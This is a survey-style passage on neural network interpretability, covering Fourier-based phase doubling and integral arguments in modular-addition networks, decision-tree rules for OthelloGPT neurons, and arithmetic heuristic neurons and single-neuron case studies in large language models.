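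If a neuron's input wave has phase φ, its output weights form the wave cos(ωc + 2φ) over the possible answers c, with twice the input phase. For the neurons of frequency 12, this rule explains more than 99 per cent of the variation in output phase.

The doubling is easiest to understand in a network like Gromov's, where a neuron squares cos A + cos B, with A = ωa + φ and B = ωb + φ. The square includes the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Since A + B = ω(a + b) + 2φ, the neuron's output contains the wave in a + b that the network needs, shifted by 2φ. Output weights with the same shift cancel the 2φ. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, proved a general version for an idealized network that maximizes the margin between the scores of right and wrong answers. Each neuron in that network has one frequency, and its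 output phase is the sum of its input phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same alignment in networks trained on a generalized form of modular addition.

Yip and colleagues also describe the phases within a cluster as roughly uniform. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. Randomly placed phases would also give a standard deviation close to the mean, so these figures show that the neurons cover the whole circle but not that training spaced them regularly. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant check on a network with 512 neurons and n = 23. Within a cluster, they averaged the cosines and sines of one, two, three and four times the phases. All the averages were close to zero, which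 is the kind of balance that lets the neurons' errors cancel.

### The integral behind the cluster

To follow a ReLU neuron exactly, first rewrite its pre-activation as a product:

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) × cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

The factor containing a − b is the same for every neuron in the cluster, so for a given pair it only scales the cluster's output. We can leave it out for now and write s for ω(a + b)/2. Each neuron's activation is then ReLU[cos(s + φ)]. The network needs the angle ω(a + b), which is 2s, so the MLP has to double s.

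Now write t for ωc. The neuron adds ReLU[cos(s + φ)] × cos(t + 2φ) to the score of answer c. If the cluster has many neurons and their phases cover the circle, adding up their contributions approximates an integral over φ:

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ, from −π to π

1. Substitute u = s + φ, so that 2φ = 2u − 2s. The integrand repeats after a full turn, so the limits can stay the same. The integral becomes ∫ ReLU[cos u] cos(t − 2s + 2u) du.
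2. Expand the last cosine into cos(t − 2s) cos 2u − sin(t − 2s) sin 2u. ReLU[cos u] has the same value at u and −u, while sin 2u changes sign, so the sine part integrates to zero.
3. ReLU[cos u] is zero except between −π/2 and π/2, where it equals cos u. What remains is cos(t − 2s) times the integral of cos u cos 2u over that range.
4. Since cos u cos 2u = ½(cos u + cos 3u), and the integrals of cos u and cos 3u over that range are 2 and −2/3, the result is ½ × (2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

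The cluster's output is therefore (2/3) cos(t − 2s) = (2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c)), which peaks at the right answer. The factor we left out can be negative, which turns the activation into ReLU[−cos(s + φ)]. This is the same as shifting every phase φ by half a turn, which shifts 2φ by a full turn, so the integral doesn't change and only the factor's size matters.

### One neuron, one rectangle

A finite cluster can only approximate an integral, as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues order a cluster's neurons by phase and treat each neuron as one rectangle. The height is the integrand's value at the neuron's phase, and the width comes from the size of the neuron's weights.

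Five neurons are enough to show this. Suppose they have equal weights and phases of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and that s is 30 degrees, so the correct answer is at t = 60 degrees. Only two neurons fire. The neuron with phase 0 has activation cos 30° = 0.87, and its output weights are largest for an answer at 0 degrees. The neuron with phase 288 has activation cos 318° = 0.74, and its output weights are largest for an answer at 144 degrees. Their outputs add up to a wave that peaks at about 59 degrees, close to the correct answer.

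A label such as "favours the answer at 144 degrees" would accurately describe the second neuron's weights but badly misdescribe what the neuron does. He and colleagues compare the process to majority voting, in which the errors in many noisy signals cancel and leave the right answer ahead.

### Bounding the error without running the inputs

To test the integral account, Yip and colleagues used an approach from Gross and colleagues (2024), who measure how well someone understands a network by how little computation they need to prove something about its behaviour. Running the MLP on every pair of inputs proves what it does, but this requires no understanding, and the computation required grows with the number of pairs. If the integral account is right, it should allow a proof from the weights alone.

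Such a proof is possible because the curve that the rectangles approximate never has a slope steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance of 0.03 radians from a neuron's phase, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most 0.06. The bound on the total error is the sum of the largest possible differences across all the rectangles, plus a term for neurons whose output phase is not exactly twice their input phase. The calculation uses each neuron's phases and width once and does not depend on the input, so one pass over the neurons bounds the error for every input pair.

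The table gives errors relative to the average size of the integral. An error of 1 would be no better than assuming the cluster contributes nothing.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Upper limit proved from the weights | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four limits are below 1, so the proof gives informative bounds for these weights, but they are far from tight. The proof adds up the worst-case error for every rectangle, whereas in the network an excess in one place partly cancels a shortfall in another. In the five-neuron cluster, for an input with s = 0, the sum gives 0.63 at the right answer instead of 2/3, an error of about 6 per cent, but the same argument guarantees only an error below about 3.9. Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to compute the cancellation efficiently, and to that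 extent they don't fully understand how the network integrates.

The proof also doesn't cover the whole network. ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the bounds in the table apply only to the |x|/2 term, which does the doubling. Bounding the error in the final scores without neglecting any terms remained future work.

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. In 78 of those 100, the doubled phase held well for every main frequency. Of the 358 clusters in the 100 networks, 295 had measured errors that were all below 0.1. The account therefore describes most, but not all, networks trained this way.

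### Approximate cosets

The integral explains how a single cluster produces its wave. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) ask what the clusters do together. They start from what they call a simple neuron. Its inputs are a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency, and its output weights form a third wave whose phase is the sum of the two input phases. The doubled phase is the special case where the two input phases are equal.

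Take n = 66 and a neuron with frequency 11. Its wave over a is cos(2π × 11a/66), which is cos(60° × a), so it depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6:

| a mod 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The wave is positive when the remainder is 0, 1 or 5. The numbers that share a remainder, such as 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, form a coset, and this wave can't tell the members of a coset apart. (The neuron itself adds the corresponding value for b before ReLU. With both phases at zero, it fires for a = 2 and b = 0, where the sum is 0.5, and is silent for a = 3 and b = 0, where the sum is 0.)

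Exact cosets require a frequency that shares a factor with n. There are none when n = 67, even at the same frequency, because 67 is prime. But 0, 6 and 12 still get similar values (1, 0.996 and 0.982). The wave falls smoothly as we move away from 0 in steps of 6, in either direction and wrapping round at 67, and it stays positive for 16 steps. McCracken and colleagues call a set like this an approximate coset. They prove that simple neurons fire only on such sets, and that neurons in later layers fire on linear combinations of them.

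This suggests a comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If an answer between 0 and 65 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 6 and remainder 3 when divided by 11, it must be 47. A cluster with frequency 11 carries information about the first remainder, and one with frequency 6 about the second. When the frequencies don't divide n, each cluster narrows the answer to an approximate set of numbers, and several clusters together identify a single number. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks trained with composite n to implement the theorem exactly. Those networks were more likely to learn frequencies that divide n, but they often learned only one, alongside others that don't divide n, and the neurons looked alike for both kinds of frequency.

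They also calculate how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random, the right answer will beat every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a probability of 90 per cent and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6 when n = 59 and 8.4 when n = 5,900, so five and nine frequencies are enough, respectively. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, and the number of frequencies in their trained networks closely fits a logarithmic curve. Consistent with this, most networks in Yip and colleagues' experiments have three to five main frequencies.

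The result shows that about log n frequencies are enough for a comfortable margin, but trained networks can use more. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency. For example, He and colleagues' network uses all 11 for n = 23. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### Clock and pizza

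In 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that networks learn modular addition in two ways, depending on their attention. In both, the embedding places a and b as points on a circle. The "clock" algorithm, which they attribute to the network of Nanda and colleagues, adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, whose direction is halfway between theirs, and the MLP then doubles that angle using the integral above.

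Pizza scores include the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, which Clock scores lack. The factor is small when a and b lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle and its direction has little effect on the scores. For n = 59 and frequency 1, the factor drops to 0.03 when a and b are 29 apart.

The network of Yip and colleagues has constant attention and so should follow the pizza formula, but that formula explained 86 per cent of the variance in its scores, while the clock formula explained 98 per cent. The cause was a weaker second wave in nearly every neuron, at twice the frequency of the main one. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(ω(a − b)) cos(ω(a + b − c)). When a and b are nearly opposite, −cos(ω(a − b)) is close to 1, so the extra term raises the right answer's score where the pizza term fails. When Yip and colleagues kept only the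 contribution from the |x| half of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula 85 per cent.

McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as two ways to carry out one general procedure, the approximate remainder theorem. Seven months later, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers made the stronger claim that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm and that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise naturally in practice.

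Their argument starts with the phases. If every neuron in a cluster has the same phase for a as for b, the cluster's pre-activations depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of the two points' sum. This sum is twice the pizza's midpoint, and plotted for all pairs it fills a disc. If the two phases are independent, the pre-activations depend on four numbers and form a torus, the surface of a ring. Under the theorem's assumptions, the clock's circle can't occur in either case.

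They then examined trained networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in a cluster's pre-activations, which formed the same disc. They also recorded which input pair (a, b) activates each neuron most strongly, using 703 trained networks (703 of each architecture, according to an appendix). With both constant and learned attention, these pairs lay mostly at or near a = b, as expected if the two phases match. The distributions for the two kinds of attention were almost identical, although the small difference was statistically significant. Networks that received a and b side by side, instead of added together, differed clearly and formed the torus.

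This view is not yet the consensus in work from 2026. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still describes the standard network as using the clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) and *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) mention clock and pizza as separate solutions, but only as background.

The case that the neurons use a single mechanism looks strong, mainly because it holds in one of the original clock networks. The case is weaker for networks in general, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report one learning rate and one weight-decay setting per architecture, and Zhong and colleagues had found that such settings affect which solution appears. Some of the dispute also seems to arise because researchers apply the names "clock" and "pizza" to different parts of the network. In Yip and colleagues' transformer, the neurons'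 main waves work like a pizza, while the final scores look more like a clock.

### Neurons that are not clean waves

The extra wave at double the frequency is the most common departure from a single wave. In the networks Yip and colleagues studied, it was the second-largest component in about 84 per cent of neurons. Without it, the predicted scores have the wrong form, even though the main frequency explains over 96 per cent of the variance in most of these neurons' pre-activations. McCracken and colleagues found such secondary waves less often in wider layers. In some very wide networks, they also found a few neurons at half the expected frequency, which earlier theory did not allow for.

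In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons in every layer with fitted waves in a and b, and accuracy stayed perfect. In transformers, this worked only for the first layer. Many neurons in later layers also contain waves in the sum a + b, as the output scores do, so no combination of separate waves in a and b can describe them.

Training also doesn't force an isolated neuron to become a wave. Memana studied a network with a single ReLU neuron and found that, with positive probability, random starting weights lead the neuron to soon output zero on every input. An appendix drafted with GPT-5.6 Sol adds a case where the neuron stays active but memorizes a single pair. In both cases, the neuron's weights end up spread equally over all frequencies. This doesn't contradict what happens in large networks, because one neuron could never learn the whole task.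 In large networks, He and colleagues find that frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner is the one that starts out strongest with its input and output phases best aligned.

### What the derivation adds, and what the symmetry makes easy

The derivation explains why the weights of the neuron with phase 288 degrees favour an answer at 144 degrees when the right one is at 60. It predicts the output phase from the input phase and shows what the other neurons add, which a response map of this one neuron would not do. It also applies to pairs that nobody has run. Goldstein showed that four neurons in Casper's transformer nearly reproduced the labels when added together, but he had no formula that implied this.

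Modular addition suits this kind of work unusually well because of its symmetry. If a increases by 1, the right answer also increases by 1 (wrapping round at n), whatever a and b were. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that this symmetry alone is enough to single out waves. They write the statistics of the training data as a set of shifts and calculate which patterns every shift leaves unchanged apart from a constant factor. These patterns are exactly the waves of the Fourier transform, so a researcher could predict the form of the neurons before training anything. This method doesn't work for Casper's rule, which has rounding and curved boundaries.

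Furuta and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on modular multiplication and reported that the models used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen attributes this to the order of the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. Relabelling each number by its exponent turns multiplication into addition, and only a few frequencies then appear, as in modular addition.

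Nguyen knew which relabelling to try because mathematicians have understood modular multiplication for centuries. Yip and colleagues had the easier task of addition, but they still describe their approach as highly labour-intensive and think it will need automated tools to be practical. If nobody knows a task's symmetries, such tools would also have to find the right way to order the inputs.

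## Fitting rules to neurons: Othello and arithmetic

A researcher who has no formula for a neuron can have a program search for a rule that predicts when the neuron fires. The program needs a list of properties to build rules from, and the true value of each property on every input. Board games supply both. The best-studied example is OthelloGPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2022 and trained on lists of moves from Othello games.

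### A model that never sees the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

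OthelloGPT has eight layers and 25.3 million parameters, and it learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It predicts the next move using only the list of moves so far. Because the games are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during a game but reaches only 7.1 per cent by move 58.

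Othello has far too many possible games to record a neuron's response to every one. But a short program can replay any list of moves and work out what is on each square, so every activation can be paired with a full description of the board. Finding a neuron's role then becomes an ordinary prediction problem, with the board as input and the activation as output.

The model also represents the board internally. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes classifying each square as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or empty, from the perspective of the player about to move, and linear probes were then over 99 per cent accurate from the end of layer 4. The labels matter because a black disc is "mine" when black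 is about to move and "theirs" when white is. A disc's colour therefore depends on both who owns it and whose turn it is, in an XOR pattern that one flat boundary can't separate.

A neuron also has only one flat boundary, but this is enough to compute an AND. If three conditions each add 1 to the pre-activation and the bias is −2.5, the pre-activation is 0.5 when all three hold and −0.5 or less otherwise.

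### L1N421 and the column below A4

The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* examines L1N421, which is neuron 421 in layer 1 (the second layer, since layers are numbered from 0). Each cell is named by its row letter and column number, so A4, B4, C4 and D4 run down one column from the edge of the board.

The search began with a position where the model's representation of square C4 seemed to change between layers. The probe gave C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs" after layer 0, but correctly gave "theirs" after layer 1. Most of the shift came from the layer 1 MLP, where L1N421 was one of the few neurons with a large effect. Its output weights push B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine". Its input traced back to the move A4, which had just been played. This makes sense because any discs that A4 traps in the column now belong to the player who just moved,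 so they are "theirs" for the next player.

The obvious rule is that L1N421 fires whenever someone plays A4. In 50 test games, this was right 44 times, and the six exceptions had something in common:

| B4 and C4 after A4 is played | Games | L1N421 | Its push toward "theirs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | Fires | Correct |
| Neither empty, at least one "mine" | 7 | Fires | Wrong for at least one square |
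| At least one empty | 6 | Silent | None |

The revised rule is that L1N421 fires if A4 was just played and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. (D4 needs no check, since it is one of the four squares that start with a disc.) This rule fits all 50 games, but it came from those same games, so new games would be a better test.

The case study also found how L1N421 checks B4. A layer 0 neuron, L0N377, inhibits L1N421 when A4 has been played but B4 has not. If B4 was played earlier in the game, three attention heads carry that information forward and silence L0N377, so L1N421 can fire. The check on C4 has not been traced.

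L1N421 doesn't check whether A4 trapped anything in the column, though Cao and colleagues describe the circuit as one for the rule about trapped lines. Its shortcut was right in 37 of the 44 games where it fired, and later layers corrected the mistake in the other seven by layer 4. The rule is also only one of several influences on C4. In the original position, L1N421 accounted for about 37 per cent of the shift, and the move A4 for about 60 per cent of L1N421's activation, so the rule explains between a fifth and a quarter of the shift.

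The rule also doesn't carry over to shifted squares. The model doesn't apply the A4 rule one column over, although a programmer would write one check for trapped discs and use it everywhere. This may be partly because D5, unlike D4, starts empty, so the same check wouldn't be enough there.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* conjectures that the model works out the board by combining very many rules of this kind. In this view, which became known as the "bag of heuristics", the model has a large collection of local rules, each usually right, instead of one procedure. The architecture gives some reason to expect this. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them before, which depends on earlier flips. A person updates the board after each move, but a transformer that finishes computing the board in layer 5 can't feed the result back into layers 1 to 5 at the next move,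 so it has to work from unfinished versions.

### From board positions to logical rules

Tracing L1N421 took many steps by hand, and OthelloGPT has 2,048 neurons in every layer. Singh and colleagues automated the description with decision trees, which predict a number by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method works like this:

1. Replay 6,000 games. For each position, record whether each of the 64 squares is "mine", "theirs" or empty, which square was just played, and which discs just flipped. This gives 320 yes-or-no properties.
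2. For each neuron, fit a regression tree that predicts the activation from these properties. At each branch, the fitting algorithm picks the question that most reduces the prediction error. No path may contain more than four questions.
3. Divide the ends of the paths into "on" and "off", choosing the cutoff that makes the predicted activations within each group as similar as possible.
4. Turn each "on" path into an AND of its answers, and join the paths with OR.

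Suppose a tree tests whether C0 is empty, then whether D1 is "theirs", then whether E2 is "mine". If it predicts an activation of 2.4 when all three conditions hold and at most 0.2 otherwise, the rule is "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". This rule holds exactly when a move to C0 would trap D1 along the diagonal, which makes the move legal.

Singh and colleagues measure the fit with R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts. In layer 5, R² exceeds 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45 per cent. Neurons that fit rules are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the model computes which moves are legal. Layers 0 to 4 seem to build the representation of the board in a more distributed way, and layer 7 appears to clean up the output, a process that simple rules don't explain well. Trees fitted better than a weighted sum of the properties or an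 older rule-learning program. They also agreed best with the neurons' input weights, in that they tended to test the squares whose probe directions the weights matched most closely.

The limit of four questions excludes some simple roles. To recognize a move that traps three discs in a line, a tree has to check the empty square, the three discs and the disc at the far end, which takes five questions.

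Some rules with an OR are also suspicious, for the same reason that a neuron in Casper's transformer couldn't fire on just two opposite corners of a rectangle. Suppose a tree's rule is that a neuron fires when C0 is legal along the diagonal (D1 "theirs", E2 "mine") or along the row (C1 "theirs", C2 "mine"). If the neuron only adds up a number for each square, it can't fire on both patterns without also firing on at least one mixture of them (D1 with C2, or C1 with E2). Either an earlier layer has already combined the squares, or the neuron sometimes misfires in ways the rule doesn't capture.

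### Removing the neurons that match a rule

Singh and colleagues first replaced the outputs of neurons whose trees had R² above 0.7 with the trees' predictions, across whole layers at a time. The model still predicted legal moves well. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their mean values, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what the rest of the model uses from these neurons.

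A finer test asked whether a neuron matters for its own pattern in particular. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of three squares that make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons matching one pattern to zero, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other one was. The results below leave out the 16 central squares, where the effect was less specific:

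| Effect on the legal move | Pattern the neurons match | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the effect is roughly five to ten times stronger for the matching pattern. This is true at the lower two thresholds, but the average fall in probability is only twice as large. In almost two thirds of cases, the move keeps more than a tenth of its original probability after the neurons that supposedly detect it are removed. Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found.

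Some neurons that match a rule raise the probability of a move, and others lower it. In the 2024 work on heuristics, removing neurons that matched legal-move patterns lowered the probability of the move by an average of 1.5 per cent in layers 3 to 6. Removing them in layer 7 raised the probability by 15 per cent, because the neurons there suppress the moves they detect. This suppression may help even out the probabilities of the legal moves.

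### A rule for flipping that failed

For a bachelor's thesis, a student tested whether individual neurons compute disc flips. The idea came from neurons such as L1N1411, whose weights suggest that it fires when a move traps discs on the diagonal that ends at C2. The student defined a family of rules, each with an end square, a direction and a number of discs to flip. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied.

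For each move, the student kept only the neurons whose rules applied, set all the others in the layer to their means, and used a probe to check whether the model still represented the right flips. The model did no better than when the student set every neuron to its mean, except in later layers, where so many neurons counted as following a rule that the test left many of them unchanged.

The student called this mild evidence against the bag of heuristics, which seems fair. The result counts against the idea that each exact flipping rule has its own small group of neurons. But L1N421 fires whether or not any discs flip, so it would not belong to this family of rules, and the model could still rely heavily on looser shortcuts. Keeping a few neurons and holding the rest fixed is also a harsher test than removing a few, and the student had checked the code thoroughly on only one example. The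 same project found that attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, so part of the board's state may never depend on a flipping rule in an MLP.

### Ranges and remainders in language models

Arithmetic prompts let researchers draw response maps even for large language models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. For addition, there are 301 × 301 = 90,601 such prompts, which fit on a grid like the ones for Casper's transformer.

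In the 8-billion-parameter model Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough for most of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues looked at maps of these neurons and sorted the patterns into types:

- Range: a number in the prompt, or the answer, lies in some interval.
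- Remainder: it leaves a particular remainder when divided by some number.
- Digit pattern: for example, it has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.
- Identical operands: the two numbers in the prompt are equal.
- Several results: the neuron promotes a small set of unrelated answers, which happens only in division.

One range neuron fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those answers, including 158, the answer to 226 − 68. Each such neuron adds a little to the right answer's score, and together they make it the highest. Remainders also appear in networks trained on modular addition, but for those networks a formula describes how the neurons' contributions combine.

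A program then labelled the neurons. If k prompts satisfied a proposed rule, the program took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active and measured what share of them satisfied the rule. For neurons that promote answers directly, it first multiplied the neuron's activation by its effect on the correct answer's score. A share of at least 0.6 counted as a match. Of the important neurons, 91 per cent matched at least one rule.

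The same threshold is much easier to pass for some rules than for others. Half of all addition prompts start with an even number, so a neuron unaffected by evenness would still score about 0.5 on the rule "the first number is even". A neuron unaffected by divisibility by 13 would score about 0.08 on the rule "the first number is divisible by 13". A label from the first rule is therefore much weaker evidence of what a neuron responds to, and the 91 per cent combines strong and weak labels.

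Ablation gives better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one type to zero, accuracy on prompts that satisfied that type's rule fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points. The effect on other prompts was smaller. The first drop was partial because every prompt also satisfies other rules. When they removed neurons for several rules that applied to the same prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number for rules that did not apply.

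They also checked why the model makes mistakes. The neurons' combined push toward the right answer was slightly weaker on prompts it got wrong than on prompts it got right. A shortage of satisfied rules wasn't the cause, because the prompts it got wrong satisfied the rules of slightly more neurons on average.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If these neurons perform arithmetic, they should also be active when the same sum appears in a word problem or a line of Python. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three. When they kept enough of these shared neurons and fixed all the other late MLP neurons at their mean values, the model retained most of its performance. Removing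 the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing random ones had little effect.

They then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97 per cent of addition and subtraction failures when the failed prompt used symbols. For multiplication, it corrected 80 to 85 per cent. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures occur when this circuit is in the wrong state. But these neurons help to write the answer, so copying their activations may simply copy the answer. The experiment is good evidence that the neurons express answers the same way across formats, but weaker evidence that they calculate them the same way.

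The labels are less stable across formats than the set of neurons. On average, 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons received exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. The figure was 53.9 per cent for addition and between 20 and 25 per cent for the other operations. Partial agreement was much higher, with the overlap in a neuron's types between two formats averaging 0.75, where 1 means identical. Some of the changes may come from scores that happen to cross the 0.6 threshold. Still, a label fitted to "226 − 68 =" may not describe what the neuron does in a word problem.

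### What the vocabulary leaves out

A fitted rule can only use properties the researcher has supplied. OthelloGPT contains neurons that fire at certain stages of the game, regardless of the moves played. The number of moves is not among the 320 properties that Singh and colleagues gave their trees, and a tree with four questions can't work it out by counting discs. The trees would therefore fit such a neuron poorly, even though "fires in the first 20 moves" might describe it perfectly.

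Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, estimated how often this happens in a transformer trained on 6 × 6 Othello, using learned features instead of raw neurons. Zhang compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine many trees and can capture far more complicated rules. If a forest succeeds where a tree fails, the tree was too simple, but if both fail, the properties themselves are probably inadequate. A single tree was enough for more than 70 per cent of the features, and the properties were inadequate for 13 to 20 per cent.

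Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the arithmetic labels have the same limitation. They chose the types by looking for patterns that people can recognize. Their program also tests only certain intervals, so a neuron that fires from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

Like a complete response map, a perfectly fitting rule can't show which of two equivalent descriptions is right. A tree for L1N421 could use the condition "B4 is not empty", but the circuit tracks whether the move B4 appears earlier in the list. Since B4 starts empty and discs never leave the board, the two conditions agree in every possible game. Finding out which one the model computes required tracing the attention heads.

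## Describing neurons from text: language models

For OthelloGPT, a program could replay any game and list what was on every square, but no such program exists for ordinary text. Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model or all the properties it might track. Researchers therefore usually run the model on a large sample of text, collect the passages where a neuron is most active, and name whatever those passages have in common.

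### The strongest examples

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a body of text, often millions of tokens long, and run the model on it.
2. Record the neuron's activation at every token.
3. Keep the 20 or so tokens with the highest activations, along with the text around them.
4. Look for a pattern and write a short description of it.

Neuroscope, a website that Nanda released in 2022, shows these lists for the neurons in a range of models. The lists are quick to read but cover very little of what a neuron does. If a neuron is active on 1 per cent of 10 million tokens, a top-20 list shows only 20 of its 100,000 activations.

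A neuron's strongest activations can also be the wrong ones to look at. The OLMo-7B neuron that supports "again" does so when its gate and its other input are both negative. In Gerstner and Schütze's sample, its activation in those cases never exceeded 1.58, while on other text it ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. The highest activations had no obvious pattern (one was on "door", another on the end of "volcanoes"), so a list of only the strongest examples would have missed "again". Their tool avoids this by listing 16 examples for each combination of gate and input signs.

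### What the weights add

A researcher can also examine a neuron's weights, by multiplying the output weights by the unembedding or by comparing the input weights with token embeddings and attention head outputs.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used output weights to refine their description of neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the scores of most capitalized tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones, as expected before a new sentence. But the lowercase tokens whose scores rise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", so the neurons probably also help the model produce web addresses, where a lowercase name follows a full stop.

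### A neuron for "an"

The best-known neuron of this kind is in GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from OpenAI. In 2023, a hackathon team investigated how the model predicts "an" instead of "a" before it has written the next word. They had trouble finding a prompt that made "an" the top prediction, but settled on one about picking fruit from an apple tree, for which the model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an".

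The team then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran the lemon prompt but gave neuron 892 in layer 31 the activation it had on the apple prompt. This restored 50 per cent of the difference between the scores of "an" and "a". Copying the whole MLP layer restored 49 per cent, so on this prompt the one neuron accounted for its layer's whole effect.

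The neuron's output weights fit this role. They have a larger dot product with the embedding of "an" than with that of any other token, and no other neuron's output weights have a larger dot product with "an". The team also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was.

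This is unusually good evidence for one neuron, because the weights, the text and the intervention are all consistent. But the patching used only one pair of prompts, and the original question is still open, because knowing that neuron 892 writes "an" doesn't explain how information about the apple reaches it.

A close match between a neuron's output weights and one token doesn't show that the neuron promotes only that token. The team used output weights to pick a neuron for "though" (neuron 1921 in layer 28), but its activation tracked that prediction much less cleanly. The neuron also promoted "however", so many of its strong activations came where the model predicted "however" instead.

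### Tracing what switches a neuron on

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied how attention heads activate such neurons, which they call next-token neurons. They took the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights, which measures how strongly the head pushes the neuron to fire. For a neuron that predicts "as", one head pushed strongly after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such" or "so long". A single neuron can therefore help predict a word in several contexts, with different heads activating it in each.

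They checked this by setting heads to zero. The probability of the predicted word fell further on prompts where the head had been active than on prompts where it hadn't, although the falls were small. They also had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to classify new prompts. Some descriptions were clearly good, but the average score for GPT-2 Large was only 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5.

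Researchers can sometimes trace a first-layer neuron's activation back to the input tokens. This is difficult because a token's effect on the neuron varies with its attention weight, which depends on the rest of the text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found heads in GPT-2 Small where this dependence is weak enough to approximate.

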